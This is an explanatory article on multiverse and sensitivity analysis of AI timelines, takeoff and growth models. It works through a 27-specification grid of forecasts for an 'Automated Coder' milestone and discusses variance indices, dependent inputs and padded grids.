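# Multiverse analysis of models of AI timelines, takeoff and economic growth

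## What the models forecast and what a multiverse analysis is

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) is a set of equations for forecasting, among other things, the year when AI will be able to do all the coding at a leading AI company. Changing one hard-to-measure parameter can move that forecast from 2028 to 2049, according to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026).

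Several research groups now build quantitative models to forecast when AI will reach some high level of ability, how quickly it will improve from there, and how it will affect economic output. Building a model requires dozens of choices about which trends to extrapolate, what numbers to use and which effects to leave out, and many of these choices have more than one reasonable answer. In a multiverse analysis, the analyst runs the model under every defensible combination of choices and reports all the results. The method comes from the analysis of experiments and surveys, and needs some adjustment to fit forecasts.

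### Three kinds of model

A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated milestone, usually given as a probability distribution over dates. Timelines models start from the hardware, researchers and better algorithms that go into AI. Modellers measure the hardware in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on a computer. An AI system's training compute is the number of FLOP its developer used to train it.

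Because algorithms improve, a developer can reach the same ability this year with fewer FLOP than last year. Modellers combine this improvement with the growth in physical compute in a single quantity, effective compute. It equals C × S, where C is physical training compute and S is software efficiency, the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, assumes that C grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and that S was growing fivefold a year in January 2026. Effective compute was therefore growing about 13-fold a year at that point. S is much harder to measure than C. Given the right records, one can count chips, but S depends on which ability one holds fixed when comparing old and new algorithms. METR lists the measurement of algorithmic progress as one of two key uncertainties behind timelines. The other is how effective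 compute translates into the share of real work that AI can do.

To forecast a date, the modeller must estimate how much effective compute the milestone requires. According to the AI Futures Project, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" set this requirement by comparison with the human brain, and two later models, Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and GATE from the research group Epoch AI, kept that method. The AI Futures Model instead sets the requirement by extrapolating AI systems' results on coding tasks. In both approaches, the forecast date is when projected effective compute reaches the requirement.

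Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from one high capability milestone to a much higher one. Modellers pick different start and end points, so "a two-year takeoff" is ambiguous unless those points are stated. A takeoff model's inputs include how much AI can contribute to AI research at the start, both in coding and in what the AI Futures Project calls research taste, which covers choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. The growing difficulty of finding new ideas and the limited supply of compute for experiments slow progress. The model's output is the length of the takeoff. The AI Futures Project's simulations range from takeoffs that last months to cases where the acceleration dies out and further progress has to wait for more hardware.

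Models of economic growth forecast economic output over time from investment, the supply of compute and the share of work that AI can do.

A timelines model supplies the date and level of ability at which a takeoff model begins, and both can supply a growth model with the share of tasks that AI performs each year. A questionable choice in one model therefore affects any model that uses its output. Growth can also affect timelines, because a larger economy can invest more in chips, which raises training compute and brings the milestones forward. GATE includes this feedback; METR notes that neither its own model nor the AI Futures Model does. The three kinds of model also overlap. The AI Futures Model uses the same formulas for timelines and takeoff, while METR's model covers only timelines because it does not treat research taste as a separate skill.

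### Milestones, and why their dates do not pool

A milestone is a level of AI ability defined precisely enough for its arrival to be dated. Forecasters use many milestones, and even the familiar term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) has no agreed meaning. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, uses AGI to mean systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. It also discusses two milestones from a large survey of AI researchers, which are in the last two rows of the table below.

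| Milestone | What has to be true | Used by |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | AI can replace the whole coding staff of a leading AI company | AI Futures Project |
| 99% automation of AI R&D | AI can do 99% of the tasks in AI research and development | METR |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | AI can do all AI research, with research taste equal to the top human researcher's | AI Futures Project |
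| Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI is at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | AI Futures Project |
| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | AI is ahead of the best humans by twice the gap between them and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks | AI Futures Project |
| High-level machine intelligence | Machines outperform humans at every task | Expert survey |
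| Full automation of labour | Machines could fully take over every occupation, whether or not employers have adopted them | Expert survey |

The survey's median date was 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and 2116, 69 years later, for full automation of labour. The average of the two, about 2081, is not a forecast of either event, and the spread on a chart showing both would reflect differences in definition more than uncertainty about AI. One can't convert between the dates by adding a constant, because the gap between them changes. Sarma and colleagues report that the median for high-level machine intelligence was 13 years earlier than in the previous round of the survey, and the median for full automation was 48 years earlier. Even with the same definition, the framing of the question can shift estimates by 10 to 15 years.

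Forecasts for similar-sounding milestones may not be comparable. METR's median for 99% automation of AI research and development is 2032. That date cannot be compared with one for the Automated Coder, because coding is only part of AI research and because METR designed its model so that automation approaches 100% but never reaches it. Analysts must therefore choose one milestone before varying anything else in a multiverse of forecasts. Some disagreement will remain even then. Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines.

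### Where multiverse analysis comes from

The statistical problem behind the method is that one data set allows many analyses. *The garden of forking paths* (Gelman and Loken, 2013) describes a hypothetical study of whether Democrats and Republicans perform differently on a mathematics test when the questions concern health care or the military. If the effect appeared only among men, a researcher could explain that men are more ideological; if it appeared only among women, the explanation could be that women are more sensitive to context. The researcher also has to decide how to treat independents and where to divide a seven-point scale of party identification. Each decision is reasonable once the researcher has seen the data.

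Gelman and Loken write the researcher's result as T(y; φ(y)), where T is a statistical test, y is the data, and φ is the set of choices about what to exclude, compare and control for. Because φ depends on y, a researcher may honestly have run only one test but would have run another if the data had come out differently. The usual calculation of statistical significance ignores this. They came to regret the word "fishing" because it suggests someone trying test after test until one gives a significant result, which they doubt is common.

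Registering the analysis plan before seeing the data stops φ from depending on the data, but the reader still sees only one of many possible analyses. In a multiverse analysis, a term that dates from 2016, researchers run all the defensible ones. *Multicurious* (Short, Breznau and colleagues, 2026), a guide to the method across disciplines, suggests counting an analysis as defensible if a researcher could justify it to peer reviewers as the only one in the paper. This test applies to whole combinations of choices, because two choices that are each sound may make no sense together.

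A specification is one complete combination of choices. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015), in *Specification Curve*, proposed plotting the estimates from all reasonable specifications in order of size, with marks underneath showing the choices behind each. They count a specification as reasonable if it fits the theory, is statistically valid and does not duplicate another. They tested a published claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people, supposedly because the names sound less threatening and people take fewer precautions. They identified five decisions in the analysis, including which storms to leave out, how to score the femininity of a name and what kind of regression to run. The reasonable options combined into 1,728 specifications, with estimates ranging from one fewer death to 12 additional deaths. Most gave an effect in the predicted direction, but only 37, about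 2%, supported the original finding.

The specifications all use the same storms and overlap heavily, so that 2% is not by itself a statistical test. To construct one, Simonsohn and colleagues randomly shuffle the names among the hurricanes, which removes any real link between name and deaths, and run all 1,728 specifications again. Repeating this many times shows what the whole curve looks like when no such link exists.

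Another approach is to have different analysts make the choices. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) gave 29 teams the same records of football players and referees and asked whether dark-skinned players are more likely than light-skinned players to get red cards. The teams' estimated odds ratios ranged from 0.89 (slightly lower odds for dark-skinned players) to 2.93 (almost three times the odds). Twenty of the 29 teams found a statistically significant effect. Neither the analysts' expertise nor their prior beliefs readily explained the differences between the estimates.

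The organisers of such projects might pick unusually contentious questions, so Aczel, Szaszi, Clelland and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, drew a stratified random sample of 100 published studies. At least five analysts reanalysed one claim from each study. Only 34% of the reanalyses gave the same effect size as the original study, within a narrow tolerance. The conclusions matched more often, with 74% of reanalyses agreeing with the original, 24% finding no effect or nothing conclusive, and 2% finding the opposite.

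The published AI forecasts resemble an unplanned many-analyst study, in which several groups work on the same question with overlapping data. They make a poor one because the groups date different milestones and borrow from each other. METR based its model on the AI Futures Model, and GATE took its method for setting the compute requirement from Cotra's report, so agreement between the groups counts for less than agreement between independent teams would.

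### From published effects to forecasts

The hurricane data already exist, and shuffling the names shows what results to expect if names have no effect. A forecast for 2035 has no equivalent test, and the event that would separate good specifications from bad ones has not happened yet. Checking a model against the past does not always help. METR thinks a backtest of its model is probably not feasible, because the model is mainly about the automation of AI research, and AI did very little of that research before 2025. This limits what one can conclude from a multiverse of forecasts. If 60% of the specifications give a date before 2035, the probability of a date before 2035 is not necessarily 60%, because the share of specifications depends on how many early and late options the analyst included. Forecasts do have the advantage that they can eventually be checked against what happens.

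Another difference is that many of the inputs are judgments. In the hurricane study, people could disagree about whether to drop the two deadliest storms, but the death counts were on record. The AI Futures Project writes that only some of its parameter values rest on data and that "the rest are intuitive guesses". METR, whose project took about 15 hours, describes its values as educated guesses drawn from other models and from asking around. It is hard to say when a guess stops being defensible, so the range of options partly reflects whom the modeller asked.

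Forecasters also adjust their models' outputs. In December 2025, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project ran the model with his own parameter values and got a median of late 2030 for the Automated Coder. He moved his personal forecast to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and for training data shortages that it leaves out. A multiverse of model runs includes that adjustment only if the analyst adds it as another choice.

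The choices inside a model come in two types. A parameter choice is the value or distribution that the modeller gives to a number. A structural choice concerns the form of the model: which variables it has, which equations link them and what it leaves out. METR's equation for automation shows both:

f = σ( v · [log(C × S) − log E] )

Here f is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, E is the effective compute at which that share is one half, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 towards 1. The number v sets the curve's steepness. METR lets 1/v range from 1.5 to 4.2, and picking a value in that range is a parameter choice. The formula implies that effective compute must grow about 4.5-fold to take automation from 50% to 73% if 1/v is 1.5, and about 67-fold if it is 4.2.

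Using σ is a structural choice. Because the curve never reaches 1, people always have some work left, which limits how fast research can go. The AI Futures Model uses a similar curve for coding, but with a ceiling above 100% (105% by default), so AI does all the coding at some finite level of ability. No value of v turns the first model into the second. A modeller who draws thousands of random parameter values can therefore get a wide distribution of dates and still have explored only one structure. The line between structural choices and parameter choices is not always sharp, since one could treat the ceiling as a parameter.

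Most work on AI models so far has examined one model at a time. The AI Futures Project runs its model many times with randomly drawn parameters, and its website lets visitors change the values. METR varied its parameters one at a time while drawing the others from their distributions. It found that the rate at which software improvements get harder to find and the slowness of automation, 1/v, delayed 99% automation the most. Sarma and colleagues call for independent groups to run open sensitivity analyses of the most influential models. As of December 2026, there appears to be no published multiverse analysis that crosses the choices in timelines, takeoff and growth models.

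METR's simplification of the AI Futures Model probably comes closest to varying the structure. METR lists seven modelling differences between the two, including the ceiling on automation, the absence of research taste and how labour and compute combine, but it changed all seven together. The change to how labour and compute combine makes the forecast date earlier while others make it later, so the two models could give similar dates partly because these effects cancel. Separating the effects would take up to 128 versions of the model (two options for each of seven choices), or somewhat fewer without the combinations that make no sense.

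## How to build a multiverse of forecasts, with an example of 27

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), published for the AI Futures Project in August 2026, contains a model with three inputs and one line of arithmetic. This model is enough to show how to build a multiverse of forecasts, and readers can check its results with a calculator. Comparing 128 versions of two much larger models, METR's model and the AI Futures Model, would take a lot of new code.

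Their model forecasts the arrival of the Automated Coder (AC) from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at leading AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no speed-up at all, so the model tracks uplift minus one and assumes that this quantity keeps doubling at a steady rate. AC arrives when uplift reaches the level at which a company would rather lose its human engineers than its AI:

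months to AC = D × log2((U* − 1) / (U0 − 1))

Here U0 is coding uplift today, U* is the uplift at AC, and D is the number of months that uplift minus one takes to double. The logarithm is the number of doublings remaining, and multiplying it by D converts it into months. Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates are 2 for U0, 5 months for D and 20 for U*. Uplift minus one has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, AC arrives in May 2028.

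### Listing the choices

The analyst first lists every decision that could move the forecast, including those the modeller made without much discussion. Three of the decisions in this model are choices of numbers, and the others are easier to miss. Lifland and colleagues extrapolate uplift here, although they could have used AI companies' revenue or the length of the tasks that AI can do, and they assume steady doubling. They also assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it. The modeller must also decide whose uplift to count, since engineers at one company may gain more from AI than engineers at another.

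A commenter on the AI Futures Project's post argued that even a large speed-up of human coders by AI is poor evidence that AI can work without them. If that is right, no value of U* is correct, and the decision to extrapolate uplift matters more than any number in the formula.

As a list of choices grows, it soon becomes impractical to run every combination of options. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research*, had AI agents run a separate multiverse analysis for each of 324 finance papers. The papers all rely on natural experiments, such as a new state law that affected some companies but not others. The agents found a median of 26 choices per paper, with 215 options between them. For each paper, one agent then picked the four to eight choices it judged most consequential to vary, and fixed each of the others at a single option with a written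 reason. The median grid had six choices and 192 specifications.

The uplift example needs less pruning. It varies the three numbers and at first leaves everything else as Lifland and colleagues set it.

### Deciding what is defensible

Short and colleagues' peer-review test is hard to apply when many of the inputs are guesses. A more concrete rule for forecasts is to include an option in the grid if published evidence supports the number or a named, informed person argues for it. A complete specification must also be roughly consistent with what has already happened.

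The illustrative table below applies the sourcing test to three options for each input. Two of the nine options have no source and are included to make the range of each input wide enough to be interesting.

| Input | Option | Source |
|---|---|---|
| U0 | 1.2 | Top of the range of 1.04 to 1.2 in a METR study |
| U0 | 2 | Kokotajlo's median |
| U0 | 4 | Average in Anthropic's internal survey, April 2026 |
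| D | 3.5 months | Growth in Anthropic's survey results, after an adjustment |
| D | 5 months | Kokotajlo's median |
| D | 8 months | None (illustrative) |
| U* | 10 | None (illustrative) |
| U* | 20 | Kokotajlo's median |
| U* | 32 | Median in the full AI Futures Model |

The evidence for both the low and high estimates of present uplift is weak. METR thinks its range is too low because developers who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part in the study. Anthropic's figure comes from employees' self-reports, which can be badly wrong. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, recalls an earlier trial in which open-source developers thought AI had sped them up by about 20% when it had slowed them down by about 20%. Epoch AI tried to avoid self-reports by asking language models how long the work of 41 core contributors to an OpenAI coding project would have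 taken without AI. By those estimates, 8% of contributor-days in the second quarter of 2026 included work that would have taken over 24 hours, up from 2% a year earlier. This suggests growing uplift, but Epoch AI treats the estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, partly because engineers without AI would have built less.

The low value for the doubling time is better documented than the high value. Anthropic's surveys put coding uplift at 1.25 in September 2025 and 4 in April 2026. Uplift minus one therefore grew 12-fold in seven months, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthen this to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model behind the later result, was ahead of the company's long-run trend. Kokotajlo uses 5 months, partly in deference to other researchers, including Lifland, who think uplift has been growing more slowly. Some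 informed people therefore favour a doubling time longer than 3.5 months, but nobody in the post argues for 8 months.

The full model gives a U* of 32 in the median case. Lifland and colleagues expect the true figure to be a little lower, because the model does not include the possibility that AI does some coding tasks less efficiently than people.

One can test a specification against the past by running the formula backwards, which gives an uplift of 1 + (U0 − 1) × 2^(−m/D) m months before August 2026. Kokotajlo's values give 1.22 for September 2025, close to the 1.25 in Anthropic's survey. U0 = 4 and D = 8 give about 2.2. Since the 4 and the 1.25 both come from Anthropic's surveys, it is hard to imagine anyone accepting the 4 but believing that uplift in September 2025 was 2.2 rather than 1.25.

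Gao and Xiao's auditing agent rates every option as valid, questionable or invalid, and questionable options stay in the grid with a flag. Of about 69,000 options, it rated 52% valid, 27% questionable and 21% invalid. The three specifications that combine U0 = 4 with D = 8 deserve that flag. Dropping them would move the average forecast only from 24.0 to 24.5 months and leave the earliest and latest forecasts unchanged.

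New data can make the test much stricter. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (November 2026) kept only the runs of the full AI Futures Model that matched a new METR estimate of how much AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic. They interpreted the estimate as a 1.7-fold acceleration. Even the most aggressive of their August distributions had given that much acceleration less than a 4% chance. When so few runs pass, the forecast depends on the tail of the distribution, where modellers have had the least reason to check their assumptions.

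### Removing combinations that cannot occur

Parts of a specification sometimes contradict each other, as an example in Kwa's note shows. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024, and Kwa asks how much more productive its researchers had become overall. The answer depends on the coding uplift, g, and on σ, the elasticity of substitution between coding and a researcher's other work. If σ is high, extra code can easily make up for a shortage of the other work, and if σ is zero, the other work is a strict bottleneck.

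Suppose that researchers used to spend half their time coding and now divide their time in the most productive way. Then a researcher's overall uplift, U, and the growth in code output, M, are:

U = [½ g^(σ − 1) + ½]^(1/(σ − 1))

M = g^σ / U^(σ − 1)

When σ is 1, U is the square root of g. If M is set to 8, σ determines g. A σ of 0.5 requires a coding uplift of about 23, a σ of 1 requires 8, and a σ of 3 requires 4.2. A σ of zero is impossible, because code output could then at most double.

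If an analyst missed this link and varied σ from 0.5 to 3 and g from 4.2 to 23 independently, the formula would give researcher uplifts from about 1.8 to over 16. But the lowest uplift implies that Anthropic's code output grew less than threefold, and the highest implies about 46-fold growth. Combinations that match the eightfold growth give uplifts between 2.75 and 3.07, so most of the apparent uncertainty comes from combinations that Anthropic's figures rule out.

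The eightfold growth is uncertain because AI may write longer code for the same job. Kwa estimates that a plausible correction would lower researcher uplift to about 2, though other METR staff disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. The note still matters for the 27-forecast grid because it suggests that coding uplift at Anthropic could be well above 4. With U0 = 8 and Kokotajlo's other medians, AC would be about seven months away.

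### Fixing the grid before running it

An analyst who has seen the forecasts may unintentionally keep the options that give the dates they prefer. Gao and Xiao guarded against this by dividing the work among agents. One agent fixed the grid and the method of statistical inference before any agent estimated an alternative specification. The agents that rebuilt the data were not allowed to test the effect the paper reported, and no agent could read published criticism of the paper it was analysing. On average, only 25% of a paper's specifications supported its claim, meaning that the effect had the published direction and a p-value below 0.10. An analyst who knew that figure in advance could have found reasons to prefer other options.

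This precaution matters more now that AI agents can do the work with little effort. *Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) warns that AI-built multiverses could make it easier for researchers to generate many results and choose the ones they like.

Forecasters rarely have such a barrier. The AI Futures Project writes that it did its best not to look at results while choosing parameter values, except that Lifland had seen the output of the simple uplift model before settling on his uplift inputs. With a formula this short, anyone choosing inputs can foresee their effect on the result, since halving D halves the wait. The 27-forecast grid has no such barrier either, because most of its options come from a post that also gives the May 2028 result. An analyst can have one person choose the options and another run the model, and can publish the options and the reasons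 for them beforehand. Short and colleagues recommend also documenting the rejected combinations, so that readers can look for bias in what the analyst left out.

### The 27 forecasts

Three inputs with three options each give 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 specifications. The table shows the number of months from August 2026 to AC under each one.

| U0 | D (months) | U* = 10 | U* = 20 | U* = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
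| 1.2 | 3.5 | 19.2 | 23.0 | 25.5 |
| 1.2 | 5 | 27.5 | 32.8 | 36.4 |
| 1.2 | 8 | 43.9 | 52.6 | 58.2 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 11.1 | 14.9 | 17.3 |
| 2 | 5 | 15.8 | 21.2 | 24.8 |
| 2 | 8 | 25.4 | 34.0 | 39.6 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 5.5 | 9.3 | 11.8 |
| 4 | 5 | 7.9 | 13.3 | 16.8 |
| 4 | 8 | 12.7 | 21.3 | 27.0 |

The forecasts range from 5.5 months (about the start of February 2027) to 58 months (June 2031), with a mean of 24 months. In nine of them, AC arrives before 2028. In their November update, Lifland and colleagues expected the Superhuman AI Researcher, a more demanding milestone than AC, to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. If they are right, the other 18 forecasts are too late.

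A common shortcut is to start from the preferred values and change one input at a time, which takes seven runs instead of 27. With Kokotajlo's medians as the starting values, changing U0 gives forecasts from 13.3 to 32.8 months, changing D gives 14.9 to 34.0, and changing U* gives 15.8 to 24.8. The seven forecasts span 13 to 34 months, less than half the range from the full grid.

Changing one input at a time misses the corners of the grid, where several inputs push the forecast in the same direction. Kokotajlo's values give a forecast of 21.2 months. Changing only U0 to 1.2 adds 11.6 months, changing only D to 8 adds 12.7, and changing only U* to 32 adds 3.5. Adding these increases to the original forecast gives about 49 months, but making all three changes together gives 58. The other nine months come from the interaction between the inputs. A low U0 and a high U* both increase the number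 of doublings, and a longer doubling time adds more months when there are more doublings. Lengthening D from 5 to 8 months adds less than five months to the forecast if U0 is 4 and U* is 10, and almost 22 months if U0 is 1.2 and U* is 32.

### Dividing up the spread

Sensitivity analysis traces the uncertainty in a model's output back to its inputs. The usual measures, which come from the mathematician Ilya Sobol and the statistician Andrea Saltelli, divide up the variance of the output. Let T be the forecast and Xi one of the inputs. The first-order index is:

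Si = Var(E[T | Xi]) / Var(T)

The averages of the nine forecasts at each of the three values of U0 are 35.5, 22.7 and 14.0 months. The variance of these averages is about 78, and the variance of all 27 forecasts is about 172, so the index for U0 is 78/172, or 45%. If somebody measured U0 exactly, the variance of the remaining forecasts would be 45% smaller on average.

The total index also counts the interactions in which an input takes part:

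STi = E[Var(T | all inputs except Xi)] / Var(T)

We fix D and U*, calculate the variance across the three values of U0, and average the result over the nine pairs of D and U*. This gives the share of the variance that would remain, on average, if everything except U0 were known.

| Input | Average forecast at each option (months) | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|---|
| U0 | 35.5, 22.7, 14.0 | 45% | 51% |
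| D | 15.3, 21.8, 35.0 | 39% | 45% |
| U* | 18.8, 24.7, 28.6 | 9% | 11% |

The remaining 6% or so of the variance comes from interactions, all of which involve D, which multiplies the number of doublings. U0 and U* do not interact with each other, because the logarithm of a ratio splits into a difference, log2(U* − 1) − log2(U0 − 1). The total indices add up to more than 100% because each interaction counts once for every input in it.

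Interactions account for only six per cent of the variance, even though the one-at-a-time runs fell far short of the full range. This is because variance reflects all 27 forecasts, most of which are near the middle, while the range depends only on the two most extreme. Someone who has to prepare for early arrival should look at the early corner of the grid even when the interaction share is small.

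A full grid soon becomes impractical. Twenty inputs with three options each would make almost 3.5 billion specifications. For larger models, analysts instead draw each input's values at random from a distribution. In Saltelli's method, they draw two independent sets of N specifications, then make one more set for each input by copying the first set and replacing that input's values with those from the second. For k inputs this takes N × (k + 2) runs, so 20 inputs with N = 1,000 need 22,000 runs. Analysts then estimate each input's total index by comparing runs that differ only in that input. The method also works for a structural choice if the analyst treats it as an input with a few labelled values.

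### Inputs that depend on each other

All these calculations treat the inputs as independent, because the grid contains every pairing equally often. But Anthropic's surveys are evidence for both U0 and D. Suppose the true uplift by the later survey was 2 instead of 4, and the earlier figure of 1.25 was correct. Uplift minus one then doubled twice over the period instead of 3.6 times, and the adjusted doubling time becomes 6.3 months instead of 3.5. If only the later survey overstates uplift, U0 should be lower and D longer. If both surveys overstate uplift minus one by the same proportion, U0 should be lower but D unchanged, because a constant bias cancels out of the growth rate. Lifland and colleagues similarly note that the bias would have to be increasing to make much difference.

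Dependence can change the spread a great deal. Two extreme cases use the same three values of U0 and D as before. In the first, the values that favor later dates occur together, so U0 = 1.2 always comes with D = 8, U0 = 2 with D = 5, and U0 = 4 with D = 3.5. In the second, the pairing is reversed, so low present uplift comes with fast growth.

| Link between U0 and D | Forecasts | Range (months) | Standard deviation (months) |
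|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | 5.5 to 58 | 13.1 |
| Low uplift with slow growth | 9 | 5.5 to 58 | 18.5 |
| Low uplift with fast growth | 9 | 13 to 27 | 4.4 |

The standard deviation differs fourfold between the two linked grids, even though both use the same options for each input. Dependence between inputs will usually be weaker in practice. The doubts about Anthropic's surveys suggest that it moves the result toward the wider spread.

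The indices also become misleading when read separately. In the grid where low uplift goes with slow growth, U0 and D each have a first-order index of 95%, since knowing either one reveals the other. Both total indices are zero, because once one is known, there is no uncertainty left about the other. An analyst who looked at only one kind of index could therefore conclude that U0 matters a great deal or not at all, depending on which kind they chose.

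The simplest fix is to treat the linked inputs as a group. In that grid, U0 and D together account for 95% of the variance and U* for 5%. Where possible, it is better to find the cause of the link and make that an input. Here the cause is how far each survey overstates uplift, so an analyst could make each survey's bias an input and calculate U0 and D from the two corrected results. Removing impossible combinations also makes inputs dependent, so anyone who has pruned a grid should check whether indices designed for independent inputs still make sense.

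### Changing the options and the structure

An index depends on the range of options as much as on the equation. U0 = 1.2 is the least defensible of the sourced options, because METR itself considers its range too low. Lifland and colleagues mention that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt privately gave another low estimate, 1.7, for the uplift to AI research and development as a whole. Uplift for coding alone was presumably higher, but 1.7 is at least a named researcher's estimate. The table shows the results of replacing 1.2 with 1.7, and then of also removing the two unsourced options.

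| Grid | Forecasts | Range (months) | U0 | D | U* | Interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 27 | 5.5 to 58 | 45% | 39% | 9% | 6% |
| U0 = 1.7 replaces 1.2 | 27 | 5.5 to 44 | 25% | 52% | 17% | 5% |
| Also without D = 8 and U* = 10 | 12 | 9 to 27 | 53% | 37% | 8% | 2% |

Replacing one of the nine numbers makes the doubling time, rather than present uplift, the input that most affects the forecast. Removing the illustrative options makes present uplift the most influential input again. The formula is the same in each case, so a claim that a forecast "mostly depends on" some input is incomplete without the range the analyst gave each input. Two groups using the same model with different ranges can disagree about which input most needs measuring.

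The forecast is sensitive to present uplift in this way because the formula uses uplift minus one. Uplifts of 1.2 and 1.7 are both modest speed-ups, but the second is 1.8 doublings ahead of the first, or 9 months at a doubling time of 5 months. The formula gives no answer for uplifts below 1, where AI slows engineers down.

The grid has so far kept the assumption of steady doubling. The AI Futures Project uses it as a reasonable default, but in the full model the doublings get shorter as AC approaches, partly because AI speeds up the research that improves it. Growth of this kind is called superexponential. A simple way to include it is to make each doubling take a fixed fraction, r, of the time of the one before. If n is the number of doublings to AC, the formula becomes:

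months to AC = D × (1 − r^n) / (1 − r)

The value r = 0.9, which makes each doubling 10% shorter than the last, is an illustration. With Kokotajlo's medians, it brings AC forward from 21 months to 18. Across the 27 specifications, the mean falls from 24 months to just under 20. The latest forecast falls from 58 months to 43, but the earliest falls by only about five days, because the acceleration has little time to build up when few doublings remain.

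Crossing the two structures with the original grid gives 54 forecasts. The choice of structure then has a first-order index of 3% and a total index of 6%, so almost half of its effect comes from interactions with other inputs. The doubling time, at 41%, now ranks slightly above present uplift, at 39%.

Those percentages understate how different the two structures are. With steady doubling, a high enough U* can put AC arbitrarily far in the future. With r = 0.9, AC can never be more than 10 × D months away, whatever U* is, because the shrinking doubling times add up to a finite total. If D is 5 months, the limit is 50 months. For someone who thinks U* might be in the hundreds, the choice of structure matters far more than this grid suggests. However, the full model's trend stays close to exponential until AC is near, so shortening each doubling by 10% from today probably starts the acceleration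 too early.

### The padding objection

A multiverse with many specifications can look more thorough than it is. Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, point out that a few poorly justified options can quickly make most of the specifications poorly justified. Suppose an analysis has five choices with two options each, and one option in each pair is clearly better justified. Only one of the 32 specifications, or 3%, uses the better option every time. With three options per choice, it is one of 243, or 0.4%. The median of all the results then mostly reflects specifications with at least one poorly justified option.

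They demonstrate the problem with simulated data on whether inflammation causes depression, so they knew that the true effect was 0.20. They combined every measure of inflammation, set of control variables and rule for outliers they could think of, which gave 1,216 specifications. The median estimated effect was 0.01, and only 27% of the results were statistically significant. A reader would reasonably have concluded that inflammation doesn't cause depression.

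For each choice, Del Giudice and Gangestad then kept the options they had good reason to expect to work equally well and dropped any that were worse. The only serious uncertainty left was whether to control for fatigue. If both inflammation and depression cause fatigue, the analysis should leave it out, but if fatigue is a step on the way from inflammation to depression, the analysis should control for it. They ran the two cases separately, with six specifications each. Leaving fatigue out, which was right for these data, gave effects between 0.14 and 0.16, all of them significant. These were slightly below 0.20, as expected with imperfect measures of inflammation. Controlling for fatigue gave effects close to zero. Sorting the choices this way reduced 1,216 confusing results to one question about cause and effect, which further research could address.

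Padding a grid of forecasts is just as easy. Kokotajlo regards 1.04 as roughly a lower bound on present uplift. Adding it as a fourth option for U0 raises the mean forecast from 24 months to 30, the latest from 58 to 77, and the share of the variance due to U0 from 45% to 54%. Nobody involved believes that 1.04 is the likely value, but listing it would give it the same weight as Kokotajlo's median.

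Analysts can exclude weak options, but this gives them room to cherry-pick. Someone sceptical of fast progress could reasonably argue for dropping U0 = 4 as inflated by self-reports, while someone who expects it could reasonably argue for dropping U0 = 1.2 as out of date. Del Giudice and Gangestad reply that their approach requires more openness, because analysts have to justify in detail why they treated options as equivalent or not. These justifications help readers spot bad exclusions, but they don't settle disagreements between informed people about which options are bad, and such disagreements are common in AI forecasting.

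When the auditing agent in Gao and Xiao's study had excluded some of a paper's own options, another agent put them back and ran a companion grid. Across the 251 claims with a companion grid, the average share of specifications that supported the claim rose only from 23% to 26%, so the exclusions were not the main reason support was low. Exclusions matter more in the uplift example, where replacing 1.2 with 1.7 takes 14 months off the latest forecast. Publishing the forecasts with and without the disputed option lets readers see how much depends on it.

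The harm padding does also depends on the purpose of the multiverse. *The Comet Toolbox*, a paper on software for brain research, distinguishes between summarising results across all specifications and finding out which decisions change them. Padding does the most harm to summaries. Adding U0 = 1.04 moves the mean by six months, but it doesn't change any of the forecasts for U0 = 2, which range from 11 to 40 months.

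Few choices in AI forecasting are between interchangeable options by Del Giudice and Gangestad's standard. For example, present uplift has one true value for any given group of engineers, but the experts disagree about what it is. This is a reason to show the forecasts as three separate sets of nine, one for each value of U0. The forecasts range from 19 to 58 months if uplift was 1.2 in August 2026, from 11 to 40 months if it was 2, and from 5.5 to 27 months if it was 4.

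## Timelines anchored to compute

The uplift formula starts from how much AI already helps engineers. An older family of forecasts starts from the effective compute that the milestone requires. If effective compute grows steadily, the wait until it reaches that requirement is:

years = log10(R / E0) / g

Here R is the requirement, E0 is the effective compute of the largest training run today, and g is the yearly growth in orders of magnitude (factors of ten). If growth is 12-fold a year, g is log10(12), or about 1.08.

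Suppose that R is 10 billion times E0, a gap of 10 orders of magnitude. At 12-fold yearly growth the gap closes in 9.3 years, and at sixfold growth in 12.9 years. Each extra order of magnitude in the requirement adds 11 months at 12-fold growth, 15 months at sixfold growth, and two and a half years at 2.5-fold growth. An error of a factor of 1,000 in the requirement therefore shifts the date by less than three years at 12-fold growth, but by seven and a half years at 2.5-fold growth.

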